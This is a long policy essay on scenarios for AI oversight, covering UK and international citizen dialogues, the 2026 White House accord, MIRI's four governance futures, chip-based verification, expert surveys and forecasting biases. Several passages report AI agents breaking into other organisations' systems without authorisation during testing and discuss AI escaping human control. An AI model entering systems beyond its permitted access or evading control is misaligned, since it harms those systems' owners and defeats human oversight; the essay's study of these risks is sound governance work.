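| AI Disappoints | Avoids the dangers of the other four | Wasted money | Divided |

Participants preferred the AI Disappoints scenario, in which progress is slower than expected and most jobs remain. One said that in this future "society is still here, and jobs are still here". Some were content to see money wasted if that avoided the risks, while others wanted to relax the constraints a little to get more benefit from AI.

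They valued capability, but agreed that safety came first and saw constraints as a way to achieve it. They held the government and regulators responsible for safe development and for protecting jobs, because they didn't expect businesses to act on their own. Some of their proposals went well beyond safety rules, such as using taxes to pay for retraining and preventing companies from making employees redundant.

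The preference for AI Disappoints is hard to interpret. The office had deliberately left out any largely favourable future, and facilitators told participants so. People who choose the mildest of five difficult futures may just want less disruption. On the office's five-point safety scale, AI Disappoints scored 4 and AI Disrupts the Workforce scored 5, so participants did not choose the future with the safest AI. They seem to have meant something broader by safety than the definition they received, which covered errors and misuse but not unemployment.

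Their choice is also weak evidence about acceptance of oversight. Some participants liked AI Disappoints for its "high constraints", but in the full scenario inaccurate systems, scarce data and departing investors slow AI down. Regulation plays no part in the slowdown, so nobody in the scenario has to accept it. Because the office had left new UK policies out of all five scenarios, participants never saw an oversight system and its drawbacks. They said they would give up some capability for safety, which is useful evidence, but they did not choose between particular institutions.

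The office also acknowledges that it carried out the work quickly and on a small scale, and that participants did not become "informed citizens" as they would in a full deliberative process. Participants found risks easier to imagine than benefits. The office attributes this partly to the scenarios, although participants had voiced more concern than excitement before reading them. Experts told the office that a large-scale public dialogue was needed. For the 2026 update, the office describes desk research, expert workshops and peer review, but no second round with the public.

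### Citizens who develop their own futures

The Global AI Dialogues gave citizens more control over the content. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags) describes one-day events between July and December 2024 with 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia. The organisers combined targeted recruitment with open registration, then selected participants at random, subject to limits that balanced gender, age and knowledge of AI. Participants received reading material checked by experts a week or two beforehand and were paid to attend.

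Groups, most of four to seven people, discussed either generative AI or facial analysis. After trying the tools, each group chose a "what if" question, such as "What if the police adopted facial analysis?" Members mapped direct and indirect consequences, voted on the most important and judged how likely they were. They then identified the people and organisations involved, described a desirable future and worked back to the measures that could produce it. Because they chose the future themselves, they avoided the difficulty the CEPS experts had with backcasting.

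In surveys after the discussions, 93% of respondents in the generative AI groups and 96% in the facial analysis groups wanted legally binding rules, in some cases alongside voluntary measures. Yet almost everyone in the generative AI groups, and at least 75% in each country's facial analysis groups, thought the technology could be part of a desirable future if it met certain requirements. An axis from "rejects AI" to "accepts AI" can't represent this combination of conditional acceptance and strong demand for oversight.

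Participants' choice of overseer varied with the technology. People who had discussed facial analysis gave high ratings to an international AI safety institute and to intergovernmental organisations, while those who had discussed generative AI favoured an independent regulator. The government ranked second or third in most countries, but not in Bolivia or Mexico. A single general question about trust in "the regulator" would not have revealed these differences.

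The dialogues were larger than the UK workshops and produced specific proposals, including opt-out policies and monitoring of facial analysis systems. They were less suited to comparing complete futures, because each group followed one question. In the closing exercise, groups also had to describe a desirable future that included the technology, which may have made them more likely to approve of it. Neither project asked participants whether they would still want their preferred overseer after a costly delay or an intrusive inspection.

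### Expert predictions and sudden shifts

Scenario writers who don't consult citizens rely on experts to imagine how the public will react. Nobody tested whether the experts in the CEPS or UK exercises could predict poll results, so their skill at this is unknown. The UK participants agreed with the experts that job losses would cause a backlash, but they had just read a scenario that included such a backlash. Experts may misjudge public reaction because people tend to overestimate how many others share their views (the false consensus effect), and AI risk panels may attract unusually worried people.

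Testing scenario forecasts of public acceptance would take little effort. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked US adults its core questions about AI twice in 2026, in February–March and June–July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Before the next round, organisers could ask a scenario panel to predict the answers, including the differences between parties and age groups. They could then compare the panel's errors with those of a simple forecast of no change.

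That rule would have worked well for some attitudes in 2026. In February, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, after the summer's break-ins and public calls for a slowdown from AI company leaders, the figure was 64% in the poll reported by the Los Angeles Times. The comparison is rough because the two pollsters gave respondents different answer options, but it shows no sign of a sudden change.

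The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. An expert who extended the early trend would have predicted the wrong direction. Scenarios that treat the public as one group could miss such a change, which would matter more if young people also protest more than older people.

Policy can change faster than opinion. Germany's government extended the lives of the country's nuclear reactors in late 2010. Within months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government had shut eight of them and passed a law to close the rest by 2022. The anti-nuclear movement had been strong in Germany for decades, so the accident probably gave political force to a view many people already held. One case can't show how often this happens, but support for AI regulation is similarly broad and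 could have little effect for years until an accident makes it urgent. Scenario writers should therefore consider what might turn a widespread opinion into a political demand, as well as how the opinion might change.

### Whether citizens should join the workshop

One argument for including citizens is that they notice gaps specialists have overlooked. When the UK participants discussed AI Disrupts the Workforce, they could not see how the economy would grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend. In the office's 2026 Transformation Economy scenario, falling consumer demand cancels almost all the growth expected from AI. No evidence shows that the participants prompted this change, but they had identified a serious weakness in the earlier scenario without specialist training.

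Citizens can also influence which drivers organisers choose. If CEPS had first consulted people who will live under an oversight system, they might well have asked for public acceptance to be a driver. Their involvement may also make the result more legitimate, but only if they can change it.

The main argument against including citizens in scenario workshops is that a few people can't represent the public. In a workshop of 20, four citizens may defer to the experts, and the organisers may treat those four citizens' views as public opinion. After two days of briefings, the citizens will also know far more than most voters, so their reactions are a worse guide to how people will respond to a headline about an accident. What people say now about an imagined inspectorate also may not predict how they will feel about a real one in 2030.

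These objections apply mainly to using citizens as a sample. They have less force when citizens suggest drivers or look for flaws in a scenario, because one person can help with that without representing anyone. Citizens would defer less to the experts if they met in separate sessions. The first could take place before the organisers choose the drivers, and the second once they have draft scenarios that include a specific overseer and its costs. A representative survey could then measure how many people share the objections raised in the second session.

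## Institutional arrangements that the scenarios describe

Scenarios describe AI overseers ranging from an auditor who works for an AI company to an inspector who can shut down its data centres. Someone who tells a pollster that they want AI oversight may be picturing either one. The table lists five arrangements in rough order of the overseer's power. Its entries on public support are inferences from how each arrangement would work, not survey findings.

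| Arrangement | Who monitors | What they can see | What they can stop | Public support it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments with outside auditors | Company staff and auditors whom the company hires | What the company shows them | Nothing directly, since they report to the company's board | Little, until an accident leads people to ask for more |
| National regulator | A government agency | Documents, test results and sometimes data centres | The sale of a model and, in stronger versions, its training | Voters who tolerate delays and keep backing the agency after elections |
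| State-led AI project | The government that is building the AI | Everything inside the project, but much less of foreign projects | Rival projects at home | Taxpayers who will fund it and trust their government with unusual power |
| International agency with inspections | Inspectors from several countries | Large data centres and registered chips | Little by itself, though members can withhold chips from a country that breaks the rules | People in each country who accept foreign inspectors |
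| International halt with verification | States acting together | Most of the world's AI chips, and perhaps some research | All AI training and use that they consider dangerous | People who will give up some benefits of AI for years or decades |

The order is rough because more power doesn't always bring more independence. A government that runs its own AI project has more control over AI than a regulator does, but it is less independent because it inspects its own work.

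### What governments had in place in late 2026

The United States relies mostly on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Eastland's count of nearly two dozen signatories probably includes people who only attended the meeting. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

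The companies promised four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives their reports and has to ensure the company fixes the problems that the internal and outside reviewers find.

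The company still controls most of this process. The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. It's a fair question, although her firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if companies had to buy them.

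Another problem is that some auditors may start work before a company has settled the standards they are supposed to check. The internal teams and auditors are due by 31 December, but CNA reports that the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for internal controls in place.

An auditor who found a dangerous model could tell the board but could not block its release. The accord was not binding, so the government could not use it to block the release either. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the signatories left open the possibility that its measures would later become law.

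The US government has taken some steps towards a larger role in AI. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine the most capable models before release, and in October he announced a federal task force that will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). But the White House has also proposed legislation that would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws (summary in AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). If Congress passed it, neither the federal government nor the states could easily set up a dedicated AI regulator.

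The EU already has one, the AI Office. It may have much less control over how companies develop a model than over how they sell it, because of the dispute over accidents during testing. Neither of the two international arrangements in the table has been set up.

### Four futures from researchers who expect a catastrophe

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, and believe that companies will probably build AI far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control its goals. They think human extinction is a likely result. They rate each future for four dangers, the last of which is that a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent:

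| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

In the light-touch future, private companies stay in charge and the government mainly helps them with security. The economy benefits quickly, and China has less reason to feel threatened than if the US military ran the research. Barnett and Scher see three ways this could end well. The United States could gain a large enough lead to impose rules on everyone else, defensive technology could stay ahead of new weapons, or countries could agree to monitor each other's projects. All three require AI's goals to be fairly easy to control. In the meantime, companies race each other, foreign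 states steal models, and developers release systems that terrorists could use to make biological weapons.

Barnett and Scher also consider this future unstable, because they expect governments to step in once AI affects national security. Events in 2026 partly support this expectation. The White House became more involved as AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, but it chose to let companies police themselves.

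In the US national project, the government takes control of American AI development, restricts exports and tries to build superhuman AI before anyone else. It then uses its lead to stop rival projects abroad. Barnett and Scher list seven ways this could fail. China may overtake the United States, or terrorists may get hold of the technology. A rival may go to war to avoid losing the race. Progress may run into limits on chips or methods. The AI may escape control. Even superhuman AI may not overcome another country's nuclear deterrent. The project's leaders may seize power, or may find the actions needed to secure the world politically impossible. Barnett and Scher oppose the project but study it because they think a US government might well try it. They want its leaders to decide in advance which warning signs would make them stop, which would be difficult for people who might have to give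 up power.

Mutual threats of sabotage involve no formal overseer. Countries hold back each other's AI by threatening to attack any project that gets too far ahead, starting with cyberattacks and ending, in extreme cases, with the destruction of data centres. This works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project and respond before it succeeds:

*detection time* + *response time* < *breakout time*

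Breakout time is how long a country would need to develop dangerous AI in secret. Suppose rivals need four months to notice a project and two months to disable it. If the breakout time is a year, they would have months to spare, but if it is five months, they would be too late. Better algorithms could shorten the breakout time by reducing the number of chips a project needs, and a smaller project would also be easier to hide.

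If rival governments rely on spying and sabotage to restrain each other's AI development, each country's security has to be good enough to keep its models away from terrorists but poor enough for its rivals to spy on them. Sabotage may also stop working as each side repairs the weaknesses the other exploited. Countries could make the arrangement more stable by admitting observers or dismantling data centres, but it would start to resemble an international agreement. Without such an agreement, intelligence agencies would probably do most of the monitoring, and the public would have little say in it.

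Barnett and Scher favour the fourth future. Governments would first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical systems needed to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. Building it would not commit them to using it. If they did use it, they would deal with any immediate emergency, pause AI development for months or years, and then begin a moratorium that could last decades. The moratorium would end when researchers had good reason to believe further development would not cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher leave open who would be in charge, but mention the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possibilities.

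The overseers would mainly monitor chips, because advanced training needs many of them and few companies can make them. If remote monitoring raised suspicion, inspectors could visit a data centre or review its logs. Barnett and Scher cite the bans on biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals as partial precedents. They acknowledge that AI will be harder to give up, because it will be extremely useful well before the point at which they think progress must stop.

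The halt requires leaders to agree that the danger is serious, which Barnett and Scher consider the hardest part. The agreement to halt must also survive changes of government better than the Iran nuclear deal did. False alarms would be damaging, and a late decision could be fatal. Whoever controlled the chips could abuse that power, and the public might come to oppose a long moratorium.

If better algorithms let people train dangerous models on fewer chips, overseers might also need to monitor smaller data centres and eventually gaming hardware. Monitoring would then burden ordinary computer owners as well as AI companies, so polls about regulating AI companies would be a poor guide to whether people would accept it.

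The comparison between the four futures is uneven. Barnett and Scher list the national project's failures in one table but spread the halt's weaknesses across hundreds of research questions. They also seem to assume that the halt works when they rate it as low risk. If several governments secretly broke it, the halt could be as dangerous as an open race and harder to observe.

### A less alarming view of the risk

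Experts at an October 2025 conference at the University of Pennsylvania were much less worried about a sudden break. Henry and Shattuck report in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* that participants expected artificial general intelligence to emerge gradually and reinforce existing powers. They thought nuclear deterrence would survive, so a lead in AI would not bring total victory. If they are right, the national project can't achieve the victory that is supposed to justify its risks. Participants also considered pre-emptive strikes on data centres unlikely, but they took cyberattacks on AI infrastructure seriously.

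They judged universal treaties "nearly impossible" because the United States, the EU and China govern AI so differently. They preferred narrow, verifiable commitments, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and not attacking AI infrastructure in peacetime. The infrastructure commitment would rule out the threats that the sabotage future depends on.

A halt could be both necessary and politically impossible, so doubts about treaties don't refute the argument about danger. The more important disagreement is about whether people will be able to control very capable AI. A reader who expects them to would rate the risk of losing control lower than "high" in the light-touch and national-project futures, which would remove much of the case for a halt. Barnett and Scher list their main assumptions in an appendix, which makes this dependence easy to see.

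Since the conference, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed testing incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These cases make loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation, but they don't settle the dispute because they are a long way from AI taking power from humanity.

### Four institutions that could work together

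*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also relies on control of advanced chips, but builds up gradually from national regulation. Regulators would give extra scrutiny to models trained with more than about 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that would rise over time so that it affected only the largest developers. Companies would report their plans for a training run, later submit a risk assessment and eventually might need permission to start. Regulators could also block a model's release. The EU's AI Office has no comparable power to approve training in advance.

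Auditors would need a way to find unreported training runs without reading customers' data. One option is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run.

An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would align national rules, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. It would take on inspections of data centres last. The IAEA, founded in 1957, did not settle its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s.

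Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would help enforce the agency's findings by selling large quantities of the best chips only to countries that followed its standards. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country that lost access would soon fall behind. Finally, the United States, its allies and leading companies could train the largest models in a joint project, which Belfield ranks above purely private or national projects for legitimacy but below both for feasibility.

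These institutions support each other. National regulators produce the records that the agency checks, the agency decides whether each country complies, and access to chips gives countries a reason to join. A government could start with national regulation and decide on the rest later.

However, Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China. Such an agency could improve safety among its members, but it could not verify the worldwide halt that Barnett and Scher want. Belfield also says the case for his institutions would be much weaker if advanced AI stopped needing enormous numbers of chips.

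He expects progress to be incremental, and he counted a US executive order that tied reporting requirements to the size of training runs as one of the steps already taken. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Small steps are easier to start than a treaty, but a new government can reverse them one at a time.

### Scenarios or proposals

Belfield calls his institutions both "scenarios" and "options", but they are closer to proposals, and all four could exist at once. He discusses smuggling, tension with China and other drawbacks, but his step-by-step paths describe only how to succeed. This is normative work in the scheme of Börjeson and colleagues.

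Barnett and Scher's four futures are closer to scenarios because they differ sharply, one can turn into another, and Barnett and Scher consider three of them unwelcome. They call the futures "illustrative" and expect the real outcome to combine elements of them. They also recommend the halt as policy, so their description of it is best read partly as advocacy.

A proposal can do well in one scenario and badly in another, but policymakers can't test it with a scenario that assumes it has succeeded. A useful scenario that includes Belfield's agency would have to leave the agency's success open. For example, a member might hide chips, or voters might object to foreign inspectors.

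### Designs that aim at legitimacy

None of these arrangements will last if people think the overseer is incompetent or working for someone else. Johann Laux, a legal scholar, suggests designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may be both. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies partly because elections, courts and the separation of powers build in distrust of those who govern. Laux derives six principles for the human oversight of AI. He wrote mainly about public bodies that use AI, so the applications of these principles to the White House accord are only illustrations.

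| Principle | What it requires | Possible application to the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Overseers show evidence that they can do the job | Auditors first prove that they can find faults planted in a test model |
| Periodical mandates | Overseers serve for limited periods | Companies change auditors every few years |
| Collective decisions | Several people judge together | At least three evaluators assess each leading model |
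| Limited competence of institutions | No institution holds all the powers | Someone other than the company chooses the auditor |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can appeal or go to court | A firm whose systems a model has entered can challenge a careless audit |
| Transparency | The public can see how oversight works and how well | Auditors publish their main findings in plain language |

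The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors reduces their temptation to be lenient in the hope of winning the next contract. But it also removes them just as they have learned how a company's systems work, and few firms may have the skills to replace them. When a group makes the decisions, its members can also reinforce each other's mistakes instead of correcting them.

Laux's argument is theoretical and doesn't test whether these principles raise public trust. The principles seem most promising where people distrust both AI and the government, since they don't require anyone to believe that overseers are honest. They also give citizens something specific to look for. The United States has done poorly on transparency, for example. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials and leading AI companies discussed rules for the most capable models at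 an August 2026 meeting, and that the government has not made those rules public.

Independent AI observatories study how AI systems affect people and publish what they find, but they can't order anyone to do anything. *Algorithms under scrunity*, a post on the site of HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, argues for them on the grounds that regulators often lack staff and react late, and companies usually commission and control their own audits. An observatory that brings together researchers, civil society groups and affected communities could look for patterns across many systems and publish results that a company would prefer to keep quiet.

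The post's main example is SyRI, a system that the Dutch government used to detect welfare fraud. It disproportionately targeted poor and migrant neighbourhoods for years before a court ruled that it violated human rights. According to HIIG, an observatory could have identified the problem earlier. That is plausible, but several of the observatories listed in the post probably would not have. OECD.AI, for instance, tracks national policies and strategies, which don't necessarily show whom an algorithm is flagging.

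Observatories would therefore need a legal right to data from developers and users of AI, as the post recommends. That right would have to cover unreleased models for observatories to investigate incidents like those of summer 2026, which happened during companies' own tests. They would also need funding that neither companies nor ministers could withdraw after a report they disliked. Even then, observatories would have no democratic mandate, and officials could ignore them.

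## Attaching probabilities to scenarios

Most scenario writers, including those at the Government Office for Science, decline to say how likely each scenario is, although a government choosing between a national regulator and an international inspectorate would want to know. Critics argue that readers then guess the probabilities themselves, usually from how vivid each scenario is.

### The case for leaving out the odds

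The office's main reason for not attaching probabilities is that AI involves deep uncertainty, in which people don't even know the range of possible outcomes. It argues that more data or calculation can't resolve this. Its scenarios also overlap, since the office expects the future to include elements of all five and perhaps to move from one to another. So if 2030 looked half like Slow Burn and half like Open Frontier, nobody could say which had come true.

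*Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) describes the wider dispute between scenario planners and forecasters. Planners think there are so many possible futures that people can judge only whether each is plausible, while forecasters think they can estimate the odds. Planners also worry that busy officials will ignore any scenario given a low probability and prepare only for the most likely one.

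Avoiding the subject of likelihood altogether is hard, though. The Government Office for Science's key findings include expectations that the market for the most advanced AI will stay highly concentrated and that global competition will continue. The first expectation counts against Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and the second counts against Augmented Growth, which has the highest score for cooperation. Readers can infer that the office probably considers these two futures less likely than some of the others, but they can't tell how much less likely.

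*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction. The researchers value forecasts but don't want planners to argue over precise numbers. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would matter enormously. But an agency dividing its budget among scenarios would find even rough odds useful.

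### What 362 experts expected

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked experts where they thought the world would be on each axis of a scenario matrix. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026, of which 237 addressed every section.

Respondents answered the two main questions by moving sliders from 0 to 100. The first asked how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) would be by 2035, with two or three capable actors at one end and dozens at the other. The second asked how coherent international AI governance would be, with all major countries following common rules with enforcement mechanisms at one end and each running its own competing framework at the other.

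The mean score for coherence was 32 and the median was 29, with more than 80% of respondents scoring it below 50. Respondents split on concentration, with 46% expecting it to continue and 54% expecting the capability to spread. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60, so an average would represent few respondents' views. CFR suggests that one camp expects progress to keep requiring more data and computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs to make frontier AI smaller and cheaper.

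The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, gives names to the four combinations. The shares below are a rough calculation that takes the coherent side as 20% and assumes that people's answers to the two questions were unrelated:

| Future | Capability | Governance | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested Hegemony | Concentrated | Fragmented | 37% |
| Fragmented Multipolarity | Diffused | Fragmented | 43% |
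| Regulated Bipolarity | Concentrated | Coherent | 9% |
| Inclusive Governance | Diffused | Coherent | 11% |

If the answers were related, the shares within each pair would change, but the two coherent futures would still have less than a fifth of respondents between them, although they take up half of the matrix. An international inspection agency would fit best into those two futures, so someone who saw only the matrix could easily overestimate the agency's chances.

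Brandt and Segal describe the 46% as people who foresee two or three capable actors. The share who expect so few is probably smaller, because that phrase labelled only the end of the slider, and someone who expected eight might reasonably have chosen a point on the same side.

CFR also asked how far certain events would shift these estimates if they happened within three years:

| Event | Effect on who can build frontier AI | Effect on governance |
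|---|---|---|
| Serious AI accident | Over 60% expect more concentration | Over 70% expect more coherence, 9% little effect |
| Binding international treaty | 43% expect more concentration | Over 70% expect more coherence |
| Large protests against AI | 22% expect concentration, 25% diffusion, 54% little effect | 44% expect more coherence, 35% little effect |
| US–China conflict | 53% expect more concentration | 53% expect more fragmentation |

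The answer about treaties and governance is close to circular, since a binding treaty is a large part of what coherent governance means. The answer about accidents is more informative, but CFR overstated it. Its summary of the survey reports that over 70% of respondents consider a serious accident "the most likely trigger for change", but CFR had asked them what effect an accident would have, not how likely one was or whether it was the most likely cause of reform. The survey closed a few weeks before OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. CFR could now ask the same people again to find out whether an actual incident changed their estimates.

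The protests in the questionnaire were about jobs, energy costs and the environment, so these answers concern public acceptance of AI itself. CFR did not ask what would happen if people turned against an overseer.

### Who answered, and what a share of answers means

CFR invited its own individual and corporate members and members of a network of foreign policy institutes. Of the roughly 230 people who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America, 5% in Europe and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific. Forty-one percent were 65 or older, and 1% were under 35. Nearly three quarters rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, and 39% with the technical side of AI.

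One of the main results varied greatly with age. Only 32% of the 95 respondents aged 65 and over expected frontier AI to stay concentrated, compared with 53% of the 64 aged 50 to 64 and 61% of the 65 aged 35 to 49. Leaving out the oldest group would raise the share expecting concentration from 46% to about 57%. Nobody knows which age group is right, but the 46–54 split evidently depends on who responded to the email.

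Even with a perfectly balanced sample, these shares would not be probabilities. Suppose 100 experts each think there is a 60% chance that governance will be fragmented. If each moves the slider to the side they think more likely, the share expecting fragmentation will be 100%, although every expert gives it a probability of 60%. The mean score of 32 is a position on a scale. It means that the average respondent expects fairly fragmented governance, not that coherent governance has a 32% chance.

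A pollster who wants probabilities has to ask respondents for them. CFR asked whether a treaty on frontier AI with legally binding obligations and verification or enforcement "beyond voluntary reporting" would be in force by 2035. This outcome is specific enough to check later, but the answers ranged from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and "unlikely" may mean 5% to one person and 30% to another.

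Experts' numerical estimates also deserve only modest trust over such a long period. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on topics where specialists had no advantage at shorter range. Nobody knows whether AI oversight is more like nuclear proliferation or border changes in this respect.

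### Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

Scenario writers add causes and events to make a future believable. Each addition makes the complete story less likely, or at best no more likely, because one more thing has to happen. The probability that a series of events *A₁* to *Aₙ* all occur is

*P*(*A₁*) × *P*(*A₂* | *A₁*) × … × *P*(*Aₙ* | *A₁*, …, *Aₙ₋₁*)

where the vertical bar means "given that". In the invented example below, each of six conditions has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have occurred.

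| Condition | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|
| A serious AI accident happens by 2029 | 70% |
| The United States and China open treaty talks | 49% |
| They agree to let inspectors into data centres | 34% |
| Both countries ratify the treaty | 24% |
| Inspectors get the access they were promised | 17% |
| People in both countries still accept the inspections in 2035 | 12% |

Each step is more likely than not, so a reader who accepts each one may finish the story convinced, even though the whole sequence has only a 12% chance of happening. That figure applies only to this route. The overall chance of accepted inspections is higher, because the two countries could also reach a treaty without an accident.

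Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people's intuitions are bad at attaching probabilities to scenarios. They described a woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They named this mistake the conjunction fallacy and argued that people judge how well a description fits Linda and treat the fit as a probability.

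They found a similar effect in forecasts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and relations would be completely suspended that year. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. In a second pair of questions, the average estimate for a 30% fall in American oil consumption was 0.22% by itself and 0.36% when the question also included a dramatic rise in oil prices.

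The same thing happened with 245 students, who gave an average probability of 2.2% to a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to such a flood following a Californian earthquake. A plausible cause seems to make an outcome easier to believe. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the causal link from a problem about age and heart attacks, the share of students who made the error fell from 58% to 29%.

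The Istanbul result has a more charitable reading, because the two groups were different people and no individual contradicted himself. Analysts who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked, in which case the lower estimate might have been the worse one. The others would then have shown a failure of imagination, which scenarios are supposed to correct. This reading can't explain the answers of the students who saw both statements about Linda side by side.

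Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main tool for judging probability. One reason is that a plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps, as in a scenario about a successful inspectorate, is easier to picture than its failure, which can happen in many individually unlikely ways.

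Wording can reduce the problem. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when people think about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers (Collins, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*). Frequencies are harder to use for AI oversight because there aren't 100 comparable worlds to count. A simpler precaution is to print the plain outcome next to the detailed story and ask for the probability of each. Among 64 graduate students with training in statistics who rated both statements about Linda, only 36% made the error.

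### When experts consider many scenarios

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasting, found that working through several scenarios can distort judgement too. For his 2005 book on political experts, he usually asked them to divide ten points among three possible outcomes, which forced the probabilities to add up to 100% (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*).

In separate experiments on the futures of Canada and Japan, Tetlock had experts judge broad outcomes, such as whether Quebec would secede, and then consider more specific scenarios that could lead to each one. Thinking through the details made many scenarios seem more likely. The experts raised some probabilities without lowering others enough to compensate, so their totals for mutually exclusive futures exceeded 100%. Experts who drew on many different ideas generally forecast better than those who relied on one big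 theory, but they were more susceptible to this error.

Dividing a scenario into more specific ones can push an expert's probabilities above 100% in total. For example, an expert might give a voluntary system of AI oversight a 70% chance of surviving until 2030 and a 30% chance of being replaced. She then considers three ways it could be replaced (a new law, a court ruling or a treaty) and gives each a 20% chance. If the three are mutually exclusive, replacement now has a 60% chance and her total is 130%. The higher estimate may be right, because she had not thought about the court ruling before, but if she keeps it, she has to cut the chance of survival to 40%.

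Scenario workshops are especially prone to producing probabilities that total more than 100%, since they recruit open-minded people and ask them to take several futures seriously. Organisers can catch this error by having participants assign probabilities to all the scenarios at once and checking the total. In one forecasting tournament, organisers trained people in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development for less than an hour a year. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, the scenario course covered drivers and best and worst cases, but also taught that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. Collins finds little evidence that teaching people about their biases improves decisions, but considers this training a rare exception.

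### From stories to forecasting questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020), Scoblic and Tetlock propose that planners use scenarios to imagine a range of futures, and that forecasters give regularly updated estimates of which one is emerging. Tetlock has a commercial interest in the idea because he co-founded Good Judgment, a company that advertises its forecasts and monitoring tool alongside the essay.

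In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman (2026) turn this proposal into a procedure. Hickman works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, and the other two work for RAND. A team writes scenarios in the usual way, then breaks each one down into drivers, more specific sub-drivers and observable signals. It rewrites the signals as questions with definite answers and keeps the questions whose answers would be most useful. Forecasters then assign probabilities to the possible answers. When the probabilities change, or an answer contradicts one of the scenarios' assumptions, the team revises the scenarios.

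Suppose a scenario has voters turning against an AI inspectorate. The driver is public acceptance of oversight, and one sub-driver is how much inconvenience people notice. A signal might be inspectors delaying a popular product, and the question might be whether, before 2029, they will delay any of the five most widely used AI models by more than 90 days. Forecasters can give that question a probability, but they would struggle to give a meaningful one for the whole story, with its characters and turning points.

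This division of labour answers much of the planners' objection. The stories can stay free of probabilities, so nobody can dismiss them by citing a low one, and the forecasts apply to outcomes that either happen or don't. It also avoids the problem of overlap between the UK scenarios, because each question would still have a definite answer if 2030 turned out to be a mix of Slow Burn and Open Frontier.

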